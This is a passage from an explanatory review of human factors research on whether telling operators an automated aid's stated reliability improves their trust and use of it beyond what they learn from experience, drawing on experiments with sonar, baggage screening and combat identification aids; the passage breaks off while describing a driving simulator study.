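# Telling operators how reliable an automated aid is, compared with letting them learn it from experience

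## What is being compared, and how is an operator's use of an aid judged?

Automated aids, such as smoke alarms, collision warnings, baggage scanners and sonar software that marks possible mines, help people detect, identify and monitor things. Nearly all of them make mistakes. An aid's reliability is the share of its outputs that are correct over a set of cases. The operator, the person who works with the aid, can learn its reliability by being told a figure or by watching the aid succeed and fail. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, run experiments to find out whether telling operators the figure adds anything to what they learn from experience.

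Two guards screen bags at an airport with the help of a detector. Before her first shift, one guard's supervisor tells her that the detector is right 90% of the time. The other guard gets no figure and learns slowly from experience how reliable it is. A detector that is right 90% of the time has about a one in eight chance of being right about all of its first 20 bags. If that happens, he may well think it is perfect. His feedback is also incomplete, because when the detector doesn't sound an alarm, he usually lets the bag through and never learns whether it held a weapon.

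The first guard has a number from the start, though she may not believe it and can't tell from it which bags the detector will get wrong. She will also watch the detector at work, so the comparison is between the number plus experience and experience alone. The longer the shift lasts, the less the number may add. The supervisor's number is the stated reliability, and giving it is disclosure. The experienced reliability is the share of correct outputs that a guard could observe. Feedback is information, after a decision, about whether the guard, the detector or both were right.

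### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, participants do a simulated task with an imperfect aid. The experimenters tell one randomly chosen group how reliable the aid is and leave the other group to find out. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university to find mines in sonar images of the sea floor. A target recognition system drew a rectangle wherever it detected a mine, and it was right on 83% of the images. Everyone worked through two blocks of 100 images with the system, one at a setting that produced few false alarms and one at a setting that produced twice as many. Before each block, the experimenters told one group which setting was in use and what percentage of false alarms to expect. They told the other group nothing about the setting, and nobody got feedback during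 these blocks.

All participants, including those not told the reliability figure, had already heard that the system was imperfect and had seen an example of each kind of right and wrong output. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of adding the figure to a general warning.

Many experiments also vary a second factor, such as how reliable the aid is or whether participants get feedback. Others replace the reliability figure with a description. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, described a collision warning system to some students as a prototype and to others as a proven industrial product, although all of them used equally reliable systems. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, gave every participant both experience and disclosure. Participants made 100 practice decisions,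 with a buzzer after each error, and then saw a table of the alarm system's true record. Because everyone received both, these experiments cannot show what disclosure adds. But the participants knew the aid about as well as anyone could, so the lack of a reliability figure can hardly explain their later mistakes.

Most participants in such studies are not guards. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust to what a system could do, by disclosure or other means. It found laboratory and online studies but no field studies, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts.

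### Hits, misses and the two measures built on them

An aid that signals whether an event is present is right if it alerts when the event is present (a hit) or stays silent when the event is absent (a correct rejection). It is wrong if it stays silent when the event is present (a miss) or alerts when the event is absent (a false alarm).

| Output of the aid in 100 images | Few false alarms | More false alarms |
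|---|---|---|
| Hits (50 images with a mine) | 39 | 45 |
| Misses (50 images with a mine) | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms (50 images without) | 6 | 12 |
| Correct rejections (50 images without) | 44 | 38 |
| Correct outputs in all | 83 | 83 |

An operator who knew only the 83% figure could not tell which of these systems she had, although one misses more than twice as many mines as the other. The choice of denominator can also mislead. The script that Knocton and colleagues read out gave the false alarm rate at the higher setting as 24% of "the trials", but the rate was 24% of the images without a mine, which is 12% of all trials.

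Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person, an aid or a team tells events from non-events, regardless of any leaning towards yes or no. It is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, after both are converted to a standard scale. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe 5 as nearly perfect. Both settings of the mine detector had a d′ of about 2, but they differed in their response criterion, which is the amount of evidence required before a yes. With a lower criterion, the detector catches more mines but gives more false alarms.

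The same measures apply to the operator. If a guard stops more bags after hearing a figure for the aid's reliability, her criterion has moved, but she may be no better at telling a dangerous bag from a harmless one. Only a rise in her sensitivity would show that she had become better at telling them apart.

### Compliance and reliance

An operator can use an aid both when it gives an alert and when it is silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is taking no action and making no check while the aid is silent. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a driver changing lanes in a car with a collision warning. If the warning sounds and she steers back, she has complied with it. If no warning sounds and she completes the change without glancing over her shoulder, she has relied on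 it. The term "dependence" covers both compliance and reliance, though recent work on machine-learning models tends to use "reliance" for both.

Studies measure an operator's use of an aid in different ways. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an experiment with a diagnostic aid for baggage images, measured compliance as the percentage of the aid's alerts after which the screener rejected the bag, and reliance as the percentage of its all-clears after which the screener passed it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* instead measured how far each person's criterion shifted from its level without the aid after a red or a green signal. The second method is more careful when operators look at the raw material themselves, because a screener who passes a harmless bag after an all-clear might have passed it anyway.

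Operators' compliance with alerts and their reliance on silence can respond to different errors. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, five groups had alarm systems whose alerts were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The 10%, 30% and 50% groups complied with alerts far less than the other two, but they kept relying on silence, which for them was correct at least 86% of the time. Mayer and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, who found that extra false alarms also reduced reliance.

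### Belief, trust and use

Telling an operator an aid's reliability might improve her belief about how often the aid is right, her trust in it, or her use of it. Calibration is the match between any one of these and the aid's actual reliability, and an operator can be well calibrated in one but not in another.

An operator's belief about an aid is the easiest thing to change. In a first study by Mayer and colleagues, 53 students read a short description of a warehouse system that none of them ever used. Those given a favourable description expected the system to work properly 95% of the time, while those given an unfavourable one expected 72%. Minutes earlier, both groups had expected automated systems in general to work properly roughly 90% of the time.

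People who correctly judge how reliable an aid is can still differ in how they use it. In Manzey's first experiment, 35 of the 56 participants had alarms that were correct half of the time or less, and all of them had seen the alarms' true record. Sixteen ignored nearly every alert, sixteen acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on practically all of them. They had no way to check an alert, so these differences came from how they used the record.

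Trust is harder to judge because it is an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, the standard source on the subject, treat it as an attitude that affects how people use automation. Experimenters usually measure it by questionnaire, but no one can say which score on a seven-point scale would be right for an aid that is correct 83% of the time. Knocton and colleagues found that the informed group trusted the mine detector more than the uninformed group did, but it is unclear whether their trust was also better calibrated. The informed group was no better at telling mines from other objects.

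Trust also only partly predicts use. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment in which an aid recommended manoeuvres, the correlation between people's rated trust and how often they followed the aid was 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other, so trust ratings accounted for about 35% and 45% of the variation in use. Operators may also have to depend on a system they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) found that people with better calibrated trust did hardly any better at the task or at catching the aid's failures.

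Operators can use an aid poorly even when their rate of agreement with it matches its reliability. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants agreed with an 87% reliable aid on 87% of trials, including 71% of the trials where it was wrong.

### What an ideal operator would do

Judging whether an operator uses an aid too little or too much requires a standard, which depends on what other information the operator has.

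Suppose first that the operator has only the aid's output, as with a remote smoke detector, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. She should then always follow any output that is right more than half the time. If the aid is right on 80% of yes/no questions, she will be too. Many people instead follow such an aid in about 80% of cases and go against it in the rest, a habit known as probability matching. They are right when they follow a correct output (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and when they go against a wrong one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of 68%. They score 12 percentage points lower because they reject outputs without any way to tell which are wrong.

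Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants matched in this way and only about 10% responded to all alarms or none. Manzey and colleagues saw much less matching, with 35 of their 56 participants settling on responding to all alarms or none. Matching can make sense when people compete. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) proves that when a great many searchers compete, the equilibrium is for each to trust the signal exactly as often as it is right, but a guard at a scanner is not competing in this way.

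The rule applies to each kind of output separately. In Manzey's group with the most trustworthy alerts, alerts were correct 90% of the time, but critical events were so common that silence was correct only 41% of the time. The best policy was therefore to intervene on every item, whether or not the aid gave an alert, but only two of the ten participants came to do so. The best policy also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, acting on an alert is the better choice whenever the alert has more than a 10% chance of being correct, so a guard who opens many harmless bags is not necessarily over-using her detector.

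The operator can often check an output before she decides. If the check always gives the right answer, it is worth making when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from checking. Suppose an error loses 10 points and a check deducts 2. Following an output that is right with probability p then loses 10 × (1 − p) points on average, which is more than 2 when p is below 80%. If the operator can also go against the output, she can skip the check when an alert is very unlikely to be correct. For example, ignoring an alert that is correct only 10% of the time loses 1 point on average, which is less than the 2 points for a check. With these values, a check is worth making for alerts that are between 20% and 80% likely to be correct.

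Real operators check more than this. When Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants verify alerts, those whose alerts were 90% false kept checking almost all of them. Each check took about eight seconds away from a second, paid task. By a rough estimate from the experiment's pay-offs, participants lost a little over one point per check, while ignoring such an alert would have lost them 0.4 points on average. The checkers were right about 98% of their alerts, so their use of the aid would seem excellent to anyone who scored only alarm decisions and left out the points lost on the other task.

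The guard who looks at the X-ray image herself is in a third situation, because she has her own evidence. She should weigh the two sources by their quality, so she should need less evidence from the image when the aid alerts and more when it doesn't. Bartlett and McCarley note that this shift should be larger the more reliable the aid is. If her errors and the aid's are independent, the two together can be more accurate than either alone.

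Accepting some advice and rejecting the rest without such a method can lower accuracy. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked through the case of an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time unaided. The user accepts the advice in half of the cases, at random, and when she rejects it she has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. Her accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, which is lower than the aid's accuracy and her own unaided accuracy. If she can partly tell good advice from bad, accepting 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong, she reaches 66%, still below the 70% she would get by accepting everything. The loss of time after a rejection is an assumption that will not hold for every task, but *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without it.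 When the aid is more accurate than the user, readiness to accept its advice improves accuracy even for users who are poor at spotting its errors.

A common definition of over-use, which Raees and Papangelis adopt, counts every acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance and every rejection of a correct one as under-reliance. By that definition, a person with no other evidence who always follows an aid that is right 80% of the time over-relies on it in one case out of five, although no one with the same evidence could do better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Their lower benchmark is the score from always following either the person or the aid, whichever is better overall. Their upper benchmark is the score from making the best choice in each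 case. They divide a person's shortfall from the upper benchmark into the loss from following the aid too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

A single stated figure can help with only the first of these losses. The guard can use it to decide how often to side with the detector. To find out which bags the detector gets wrong, she needs other information, such as the images themselves, feedback on her decisions, or a rating that comes with each alert.

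## How well do operators learn an aid's reliability from experience alone?

An operator sees only a sample of an aid's outputs, and a small sample can mislead even someone who remembers every case. If an aid is right with probability p and its errors occur at random, the share of correct outputs in n cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an aid that is right 90% of the time, the standard error over 20 cases is √(0.09/20), or about 7 percentage points. About 12% of operators would see no errors in those 20 cases, and another 13% would see at least four, which would give them reason to think the aid was right at most 80% of the time.

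The standard error falls slowly as cases accumulate, to 3 points after 100 cases and 1 point after 900. To learn how far to trust an alert, an operator also needs a large sample of alerts, which may be rare. If a baggage detector sounds on one bag in 20, a guard has to screen about 2,000 bags to see 100 alerts.

### Finding out whether the aid was right

These figures hold if the operator learns the truth about every case, but in many jobs she learns it only for some. The guard at the scanner opens bags only after alerts, so she finds out whether an alert was correct but not whether the detector missed something in the other bags.

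An operator who learns only from an aid's alerts can badly misjudge its reliability. The sonar mine detector was equally reliable at both of its settings, but 39 of its 45 alerts (87%) were correct at the setting with few false alarms, compared with 45 of 57 (79%) at the other. An operator who learned only from alerts would conclude that the detector had become less reliable when someone switched it to the second setting, although the switch had only replaced some misses with false alarms.

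An operator's own habits can also keep her from learning how reliable an aid is. A guard who ignores a detector's alerts no longer opens the bags it flags, so she will not discover that a software update has made it more accurate.

An operator who gets no feedback can only compare the aid's answers with her own. If she is right on 65% of yes/no questions and her errors are independent of the aid's, an aid with reliability p agrees with her in a share 0.65p + 0.35(1 − p) of cases, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. She would agree with a 70% reliable aid 56% of the time and with a 90% reliable aid 62% of the time. A 20-point difference in reliability therefore produces only a 6-point difference in agreement, and over 50 cases chance alone moves the agreement rate by about 7 points. Even a perfect aid would disagree with her 35% of the time, and she might well blame the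 aid for those disagreements.

### When the operator gets feedback on every case

Some experiments remove these obstacles. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022), Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues had people classify vessels on a sea chart, using a set of rules and an automated adviser. For each vessel, participants chose a type, rated their confidence, saw the aid's advice and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the correct answer next to their own and the aid's, and they moved a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct. The team fixed the number of errors the aid made in each short run of vessels, so unlucky samples can explain little of the error in participants' estimates.

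In a companion experiment with the same task, the aid was right on 90% of the first 40 vessels for one group and on 60% for another. Its accuracy then changed to 75% for both groups, without warning, for the next 80 vessels. Across the team's experiments, average estimates moved slowly towards the true reliability and never fully reached it. Participants also gave much higher estimates just after a correct answer than just after an error, although one more outcome adds little evidence about reliability once an operator has seen fifty.

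Hutchinson's 2022 paper reports two experiments with larger swings in reliability. In the first, the aid's reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels for two of the groups, one starting at 95% and the other at 55%. In the second, a 90% reliable aid fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels, then returned to 90% for the last 80. A period of low reliability lowered participants' estimates even after the aid had recovered. Participants in the first experiment received no reliability figure, but the team told those in the second that the aid's past record was 90%, which was wrong during the drop, so the second experiment doesn't test experience alone.

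The slider may account for part of the shortfall, because it returned to 50% before each estimate and could have pulled estimates towards the middle of the scale. Still, participants followed changes in reliability better than they judged its level. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and examines how both vary with users' exposure to a decision support system and with how noticeable its errors are.

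Participants' estimates of the aid's reliability only partly explained whether they accepted its advice. They were more likely to accept it when they rated the aid as more reliable than their own classifications, but after a period of low reliability, their acceptance and their estimates diverged.

### How people update their estimates

To find out what rule people follow, researchers later fitted seven models of learning to the estimates of 240 participants from these three experiments. They added a baseline model with no learning. Each model predicts a participant's next estimate from the aid's record of right and wrong answers so far.

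In one model, the participant estimates the aid's reliability as the share of correct answers in its whole record, with a prior belief counting as a few imaginary earlier cases. Old and new outcomes have equal weight. This is the right method for an aid whose reliability never changes.

The delta rule updates the estimate of an aid's reliability after each outcome, scored 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The new estimate is the old one plus α × (outcome − old estimate), where α is the learning rate. More surprising outcomes therefore change the estimate more, and old outcomes gradually lose their influence. With an estimate of 80% and a learning rate of 0.1, a correct answer raises the estimate to 82% and an error lowers it to 72%.

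A two-speed version of the delta rule keeps two estimates of the aid's reliability, one updated slowly and one quickly. The participant normally reports the slow estimate. When the two differ by more than some threshold, suggesting that the aid has changed, she reports the fast one.

Three further models assume that people consult particular memories. In the first, a participant recalls a single past case, most likely a recent one. In the second, she goes by either the latest outcome or the average of all earlier ones. In the third, she looks for earlier moments when the aid had just produced the same run of right and wrong answers, and expects whatever followed then. In the last model, a participant keeps her estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong, then forms a new one starting from the point where the aid seems to have changed. She may later decide that it had not changed.

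The researchers scored each model on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-speed delta rule scored best in seven of the eight experimental conditions and second best in the other, where one unusual participant changed the result. The ordinary delta rule fitted fairly well but could not reproduce both the sharp reaction to the latest outcome and the slow drift over dozens of vessels.

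Participants differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. For 83% of participants, one model was clearly the best, and the table groups these participants by their best model. Each range shows the lowest and highest values across the eight conditions.

| How the participant's estimate changes | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| After every outcome, by the delta rule at one or two speeds | 26–61% |
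| By recalling one recent case, or the latest case or the average | 0–43% |
| Only after strong evidence that the aid has changed | 9–37% |
| Not at all | 7–47% |
| By counting all outcomes equally | 0–9% |
| By matching the latest run of outcomes to earlier ones | 0–4% |

Hardly anyone kept count of how often the aid was right. Whether that is a fault depends on the aid. If an aid is right on 90 of its first 100 cases and then on only 10 of the next 20, someone who counts, with no strong prior belief, still puts its reliability at 83%, while a delta-rule learner with a learning rate of 0.1 puts it at about 55%. Giving older cases less weight, as the delta rule does, is useful when the aid may break, drift or come under attack.

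Forgetting old outcomes limits how precisely an operator can learn a stable aid's reliability, however much experience she has. If she learns by a delta rule with a rate of 0.1, her estimate for a 90% reliable aid keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. That is no more precise than averaging only the last 19 outcomes. The size of the fluctuation depends on the rate, but any constant rate leaves some. Telling her the aid's reliability could in principle supply the missing precision, although people often act differently on probabilities they have read than on those they have experienced, which psychologists call the description–experience gap.

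*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with similar results, based on a general theory of human memory. The model simulates people who searched aerial images with either an instant automated cue that was 70% reliable or a perfect cue from a human commander that took five seconds. In the model, each experience with a cue leaves a memory that fades with time and strengthens with repetition. Expectations about the aid blend these memories, so recent and frequent experiences have the most influence. The model's estimate of the aid's reliability was close to the ratings that people gave after the same amount of experience.

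### Do failures count for too much?

Trust also changes from case to case, and it falls further after a failure than it rises after a success. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured this in 75 people, who first looked at 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, participants picked which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an aid and made a final choice. They then saw whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how reliable it was.

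In Yang's data, pooled across three levels of reliability, correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Among participants who were right both before and after the recommendation, a success added 1.2 points and a failure took away 3.7. Even an unbiased learner would show a gap like this, though psychologists often describe it as a negativity bias. An aid that is right 80% of the time has four successes for every failure, so an estimate of its reliability stays level only if each failure lowers it four times as much as each success raises it. The delta rule does this when the estimate is 80%. Yang's ratios were about three to one. The comparison is rough because trust is not a probability, but it gives no sign that people overreacted to failures.

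A clearer distortion is that trust also depended on whether the aid's recommendation changed the participant's answer. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when she gave up a correct answer to follow it, but by only 3.7 when she kept her answer and was right. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it led her to fix an error and by 1.2 when she had already chosen correctly. Giving more credit for fixing an error makes some sense if she wants to know what the aid adds to her own judgement. But it distorts her view of how often the aid is right, because two operators who see the same outputs can end up with different levels of trust.

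Despite these distortions, participants learned roughly how reliable the aid was. By the end, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Trust varied a lot between individuals, most of all with the 70% aid, where the standard deviation was 26 points.

### When reliability rises or falls and nobody gets feedback

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people to judge, without feedback, whether images of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, had more blue or more orange. An aid gave its answer before each image, which stayed on screen for 1.2 seconds. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between blocks, but they weren't given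 any figures.

Trust fell in both groups. Participants with the declining aid trusted it slightly more during the perfect first block, and their trust then fell after a delay. Trust in the improving aid kept falling even as the aid approached perfection. Rittenberg and his colleagues suggest that later successes could not restore the trust lost during the poor start. In their second experiment, 49 new participants began with an aid that was 70% reliable, became perfect in the fourth block and stayed perfect. This time trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off.

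The lack of feedback could also explain the first result, since participants who can compare the aid only with their own unreliable judgement will hardly see it improve. It can't be the whole explanation, because trust rose in the second experiment, where the aid improved less. But the two groups are hard to compare, because the team recruited them at different times and the group whose aid started at 70% trusted it less in the first block than the other group trusted the 50% aid.

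Participants in the second experiment scored between 80% and 85% in every block, including three blocks in which the aid made no mistakes. They would have scored 100% on the 150 images in those three blocks if they had always followed the aid, so they went against it on 15% to 20% of them.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the 50% to 100% design with 80 online participants, but had them answer both before and after seeing the aid's recommendation, to measure use directly. Trust stayed flat in both groups. When participants disagreed with the aid, the rate at which they switched to its answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the declining one. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

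Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on an aid can follow its reliability even when their trust does not. But the participants may not have learned anything about the aid. When a perfect aid disagrees with someone, that person's answer is always wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. They will therefore switch to a better aid's answer more often, even if they have no idea that the aid is better. Final accuracy also rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but it would have done so even if participants had switched at the same rate regardless of reliability.

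### Noticing a small decline

Operators may also need to notice that an aid they know has become less reliable. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. The aid was at first right either 75% or 90% of the time. After at least 60 training cases, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points for the next 100 cases. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a button when they first judged that it had become permanently less reliable. These conditions make a decline easier to notice, since most operators have other things to think about besides whether their aid is getting worse.

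The table gives the chance that a typical participant had reported a decline by the end of the 100 cases, calculated from the curves Tan and colleagues fitted.

| Actual drop in reliability | Aid at first 75% reliable | Aid at first 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Most people eventually noticed a 10-point drop, but only about 14% had reported it after 20 cases, and it took roughly 40 cases for half of them to do so. The delay is partly due to the same statistical limit. When a 90% aid drops to 80%, the expected number of errors in 20 cases rises from two to four, but four errors in 20 cases is not unusual for a 90% aid.

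Tan and colleagues stress that people who began with the 90% aid needed a larger drop before half of them reported it (4.6 points after 100 cases, against 2.5 for those who began with the 75% aid). They take this as a sign that a good early record makes operators dismiss errors as chance. But the top row of the table suggests that people with the 75% aid were quicker to report a decline partly because they were readier to report one even when nothing had changed. Those with the 90% aid were more cautious but better at telling a real drop from none. Their task was easier, because a fall from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth.

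### Learning how to use the aid

An operator can learn to use an aid well without forming an exact estimate of its reliability. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 trials with feedback after each one, without telling them how reliable the aid was. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while the aid searched four drone photographs for people. They could look at only one display at a time, so checking the photographs took time away from centring the circle. The aid was right in 80 trials. It gave 30 alerts, 21 of them correct (70%), and stayed silent 70 times, 59 of them correctly (84%).

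The students checked the photographs less and less. Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the share of alerts they acted on without looking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%. Their detection scores stayed about the same, while their joystick scores rose by 29%. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the joystick, but the students also spent more of their time on it.

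Most of the students had settled on doing nearly the same thing every time, and few were probability matching. The average rates were moving towards 70% and 84%, which looks like matching, because they combined students with opposite habits. In the last 25 trials, 20 of the 41 students accepted more than 90% of silences unchecked, and only six accepted fewer than 10%. About 15 students acted on nearly all alerts without looking, and about as many hardly ever did.

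Schuler and Yang attributed the difference to the aid's clearer record when it was silent. The students had also seen more than twice as many silences as alerts. Even a student who had counted all 30 alerts would have estimated their accuracy with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 4 for silences. After the first 25 trials, which included seven or eight alerts, the standard error for alerts would have been about 17 points. Feedback on every trial led about half of the students to accept silence almost without checking, but left them divided over alerts, which were rarer and more often wrong.

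## Do operators who are told the reliability use the aid better than those who are not?

Telling people an aid's reliability usually helps them use the aid as much as its reliability warrants. There is much less evidence that it helps them do the task better. Only a few experiments have addressed the question, most of them small, and two studies that found no benefit lacked a proper comparison group.

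### An aid that can only recognise friends

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) ran the most informative experiment, on a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. According to *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant's (2009) summary of the Canadian defence research project behind the experiment, a unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend without a working transponder. The simulated device in the experiment was always right when it identified a friend, and otherwise it reported "unknown".

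Twenty-four people used this aid to decide whom to shoot. The experimenters told half of them how likely an "unknown" target was to be an enemy. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) classes this figure as a predictive value, the chance that a particular kind of output is correct. Participants had trouble estimating the aid's reliability for themselves, unsurprisingly, since the word "unknown" does not indicate a probability. Bryant reports that those who knew the true figure trusted the aid and used it more appropriately.

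To judge whether participants used the aid appropriately, the team calculated each participant's response criterion from how often she shot enemies and how often she shot friends. If she takes "unknown" as a sign of an enemy, she will shoot on weaker visual evidence, so both rates rise and her criterion falls. The team then compared her criterion with the best possible one.

If p is the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy, the best criterion for those targets is

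c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of missing an enemy)] / d′

Suppose that 100 of 200 soldiers are enemies and the device recognises 75 of the 100 friends. It reports "unknown" for the other 125 soldiers, 100 of whom are enemies, so the probability p that an "unknown" soldier is an enemy is 80%. If the device recognises only 50 friends, p falls to 67%. For someone with a d′ of 2 who considers both errors equally bad, the best criterion is 0 without the device, −0.35 with the worse device and −0.69 with the better one. She is under-using the better device if her criterion stays at 0, and over-using the worse one if it drops to −0.69.

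Whether someone is under-using the device depends on how bad each error is. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as missing an enemy, the best criterion with the better device is 0, and the person who seemed to under-use it is using it perfectly. Experimenters can set how bad each error is by awarding and deducting points, but participants may still dislike shooting a friend more than the points imply. Shifts in the criterion are safer to interpret than its level, because the criterion should be 0.35 lower with the better device than with the worse one, however bad each error is, as long as that stays the same for both devices.

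The criterion is also a far more sensitive measure than accuracy. With the better device, the person in this example would be right about 84% of "unknown" targets if she kept her criterion at 0, 88% if she moved it halfway to the best value, and 89% if she moved it all the way. If people who were not told the reliability moved halfway and people who were told moved all the way, the two groups would use the aid very differently, but their accuracy would differ by only one percentage point. An experiment with 100 such decisions per person would need well over 100 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

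Wang and colleagues had 12 people in each group, so the direction of their result is more credible than its size. With groups that small, a difference in averages is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, so a small real effect will either be missed or overestimated.

Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes an email from Justin Hollands, one of Wang's co-authors, describing a similar finding. He and his colleagues tested a system that detects targets for a soldier, and participants who were told about its bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. People also detected targets much better with the system than without it, whatever its bias, so much of the benefit did not depend on knowing about the bias. The two experiments are not fully independent evidence, since Hollands worked on both.

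### Believing a figure and acting on it

Wang and colleagues also asked participants how reliable they thought the aid was and how much they trusted it. Those who thought it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to use it more. But belief and use were not highly correlated. Bryant takes this to mean that belief affects use through trust. On this view, a soldier might accept that 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies and still be unwilling to let the device influence her decision to shoot.

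Such a chain would produce a weak correlation between belief and use. If belief affects use only through trust, and each link has a correlation of 0.5, belief and use will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But with 24 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of 0.25 would produce a significant result only about one time in five. The result therefore fits Bryant's account but doesn't rule out a direct effect of belief on use. Disclosure may also have weakened the correlation, because people told the same figure will differ less in what they believe.

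In the first experiment, participants who trusted the aid more also tended to use it more, but a second experiment in the same project makes it less certain that changing trust changes use. The researchers varied how the user activated the aid and what form its output took. Both changes affected how much participants trusted the aid, but generally not how much they used it. Bryant suggests that such changes in trust may go on to influence use, but this experiment gave little sign of it.

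### When the figure meets experience

Operators in Wang's experiment had a reliability figure while they worked, whereas Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and colleagues (2002) gave the figure afterwards. Their participants viewed 200 slides of military terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from either an automated or a human aid. The experimenters then told half of the participants how many errors the aid had made. All participants rated the aid's performance and chose whether to depend on it for 10 trials, drawn at random from the 200 they had just done.

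Du and colleagues report that participants who knew the number of errors rated the aid more favourably, whether it was automated or human. This suggests that after 200 trials the others had a worse impression of the aid than its record deserved, perhaps because the errors were easier to remember than the successes. But Du and colleagues describe a benefit only in the ratings, not in the choices that followed. Those choices concerned trials that were already over, so the experiment also could not show whether people who knew the record would have worked with the aid differently afterwards.

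Telling operators how reliable an aid is may also change how they react to its later errors. An operator who expects an error in every ten cases learns very little from a single error, but she would have to revise her opinion of the aid if she had expected it to be perfect.

A reliability figure could also make the operator's initial belief firmer. Suppose two pilots both think an aid is right 90% of the time. The first is guessing and gives her estimate as much weight as five earlier cases. The second has heard the figure from the manufacturer and gives it as much weight as 50 cases. If both update their estimates by counting outcomes, one error lowers the first pilot's estimate to 4.5/6, or 75%, and the second pilot's to 45/51, or 88%. The second pilot is less likely to abandon a good aid after an unlucky start, but she will also be slower to notice if the aid has become worse.

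Stated reliability figures gave no such protection in a driving experiment by Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, reported in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*. In a simulator, 41 students acted as ambulance drivers who had to collect three patients and return to the hospital as quickly as possible. They studied the best route for 12 minutes, then drove it twice with a navigation aid. The experimenters told them before one run that the aid was 75% reliable and before the other that it was 95% reliable. Half of the drivers heard the lower figure first.

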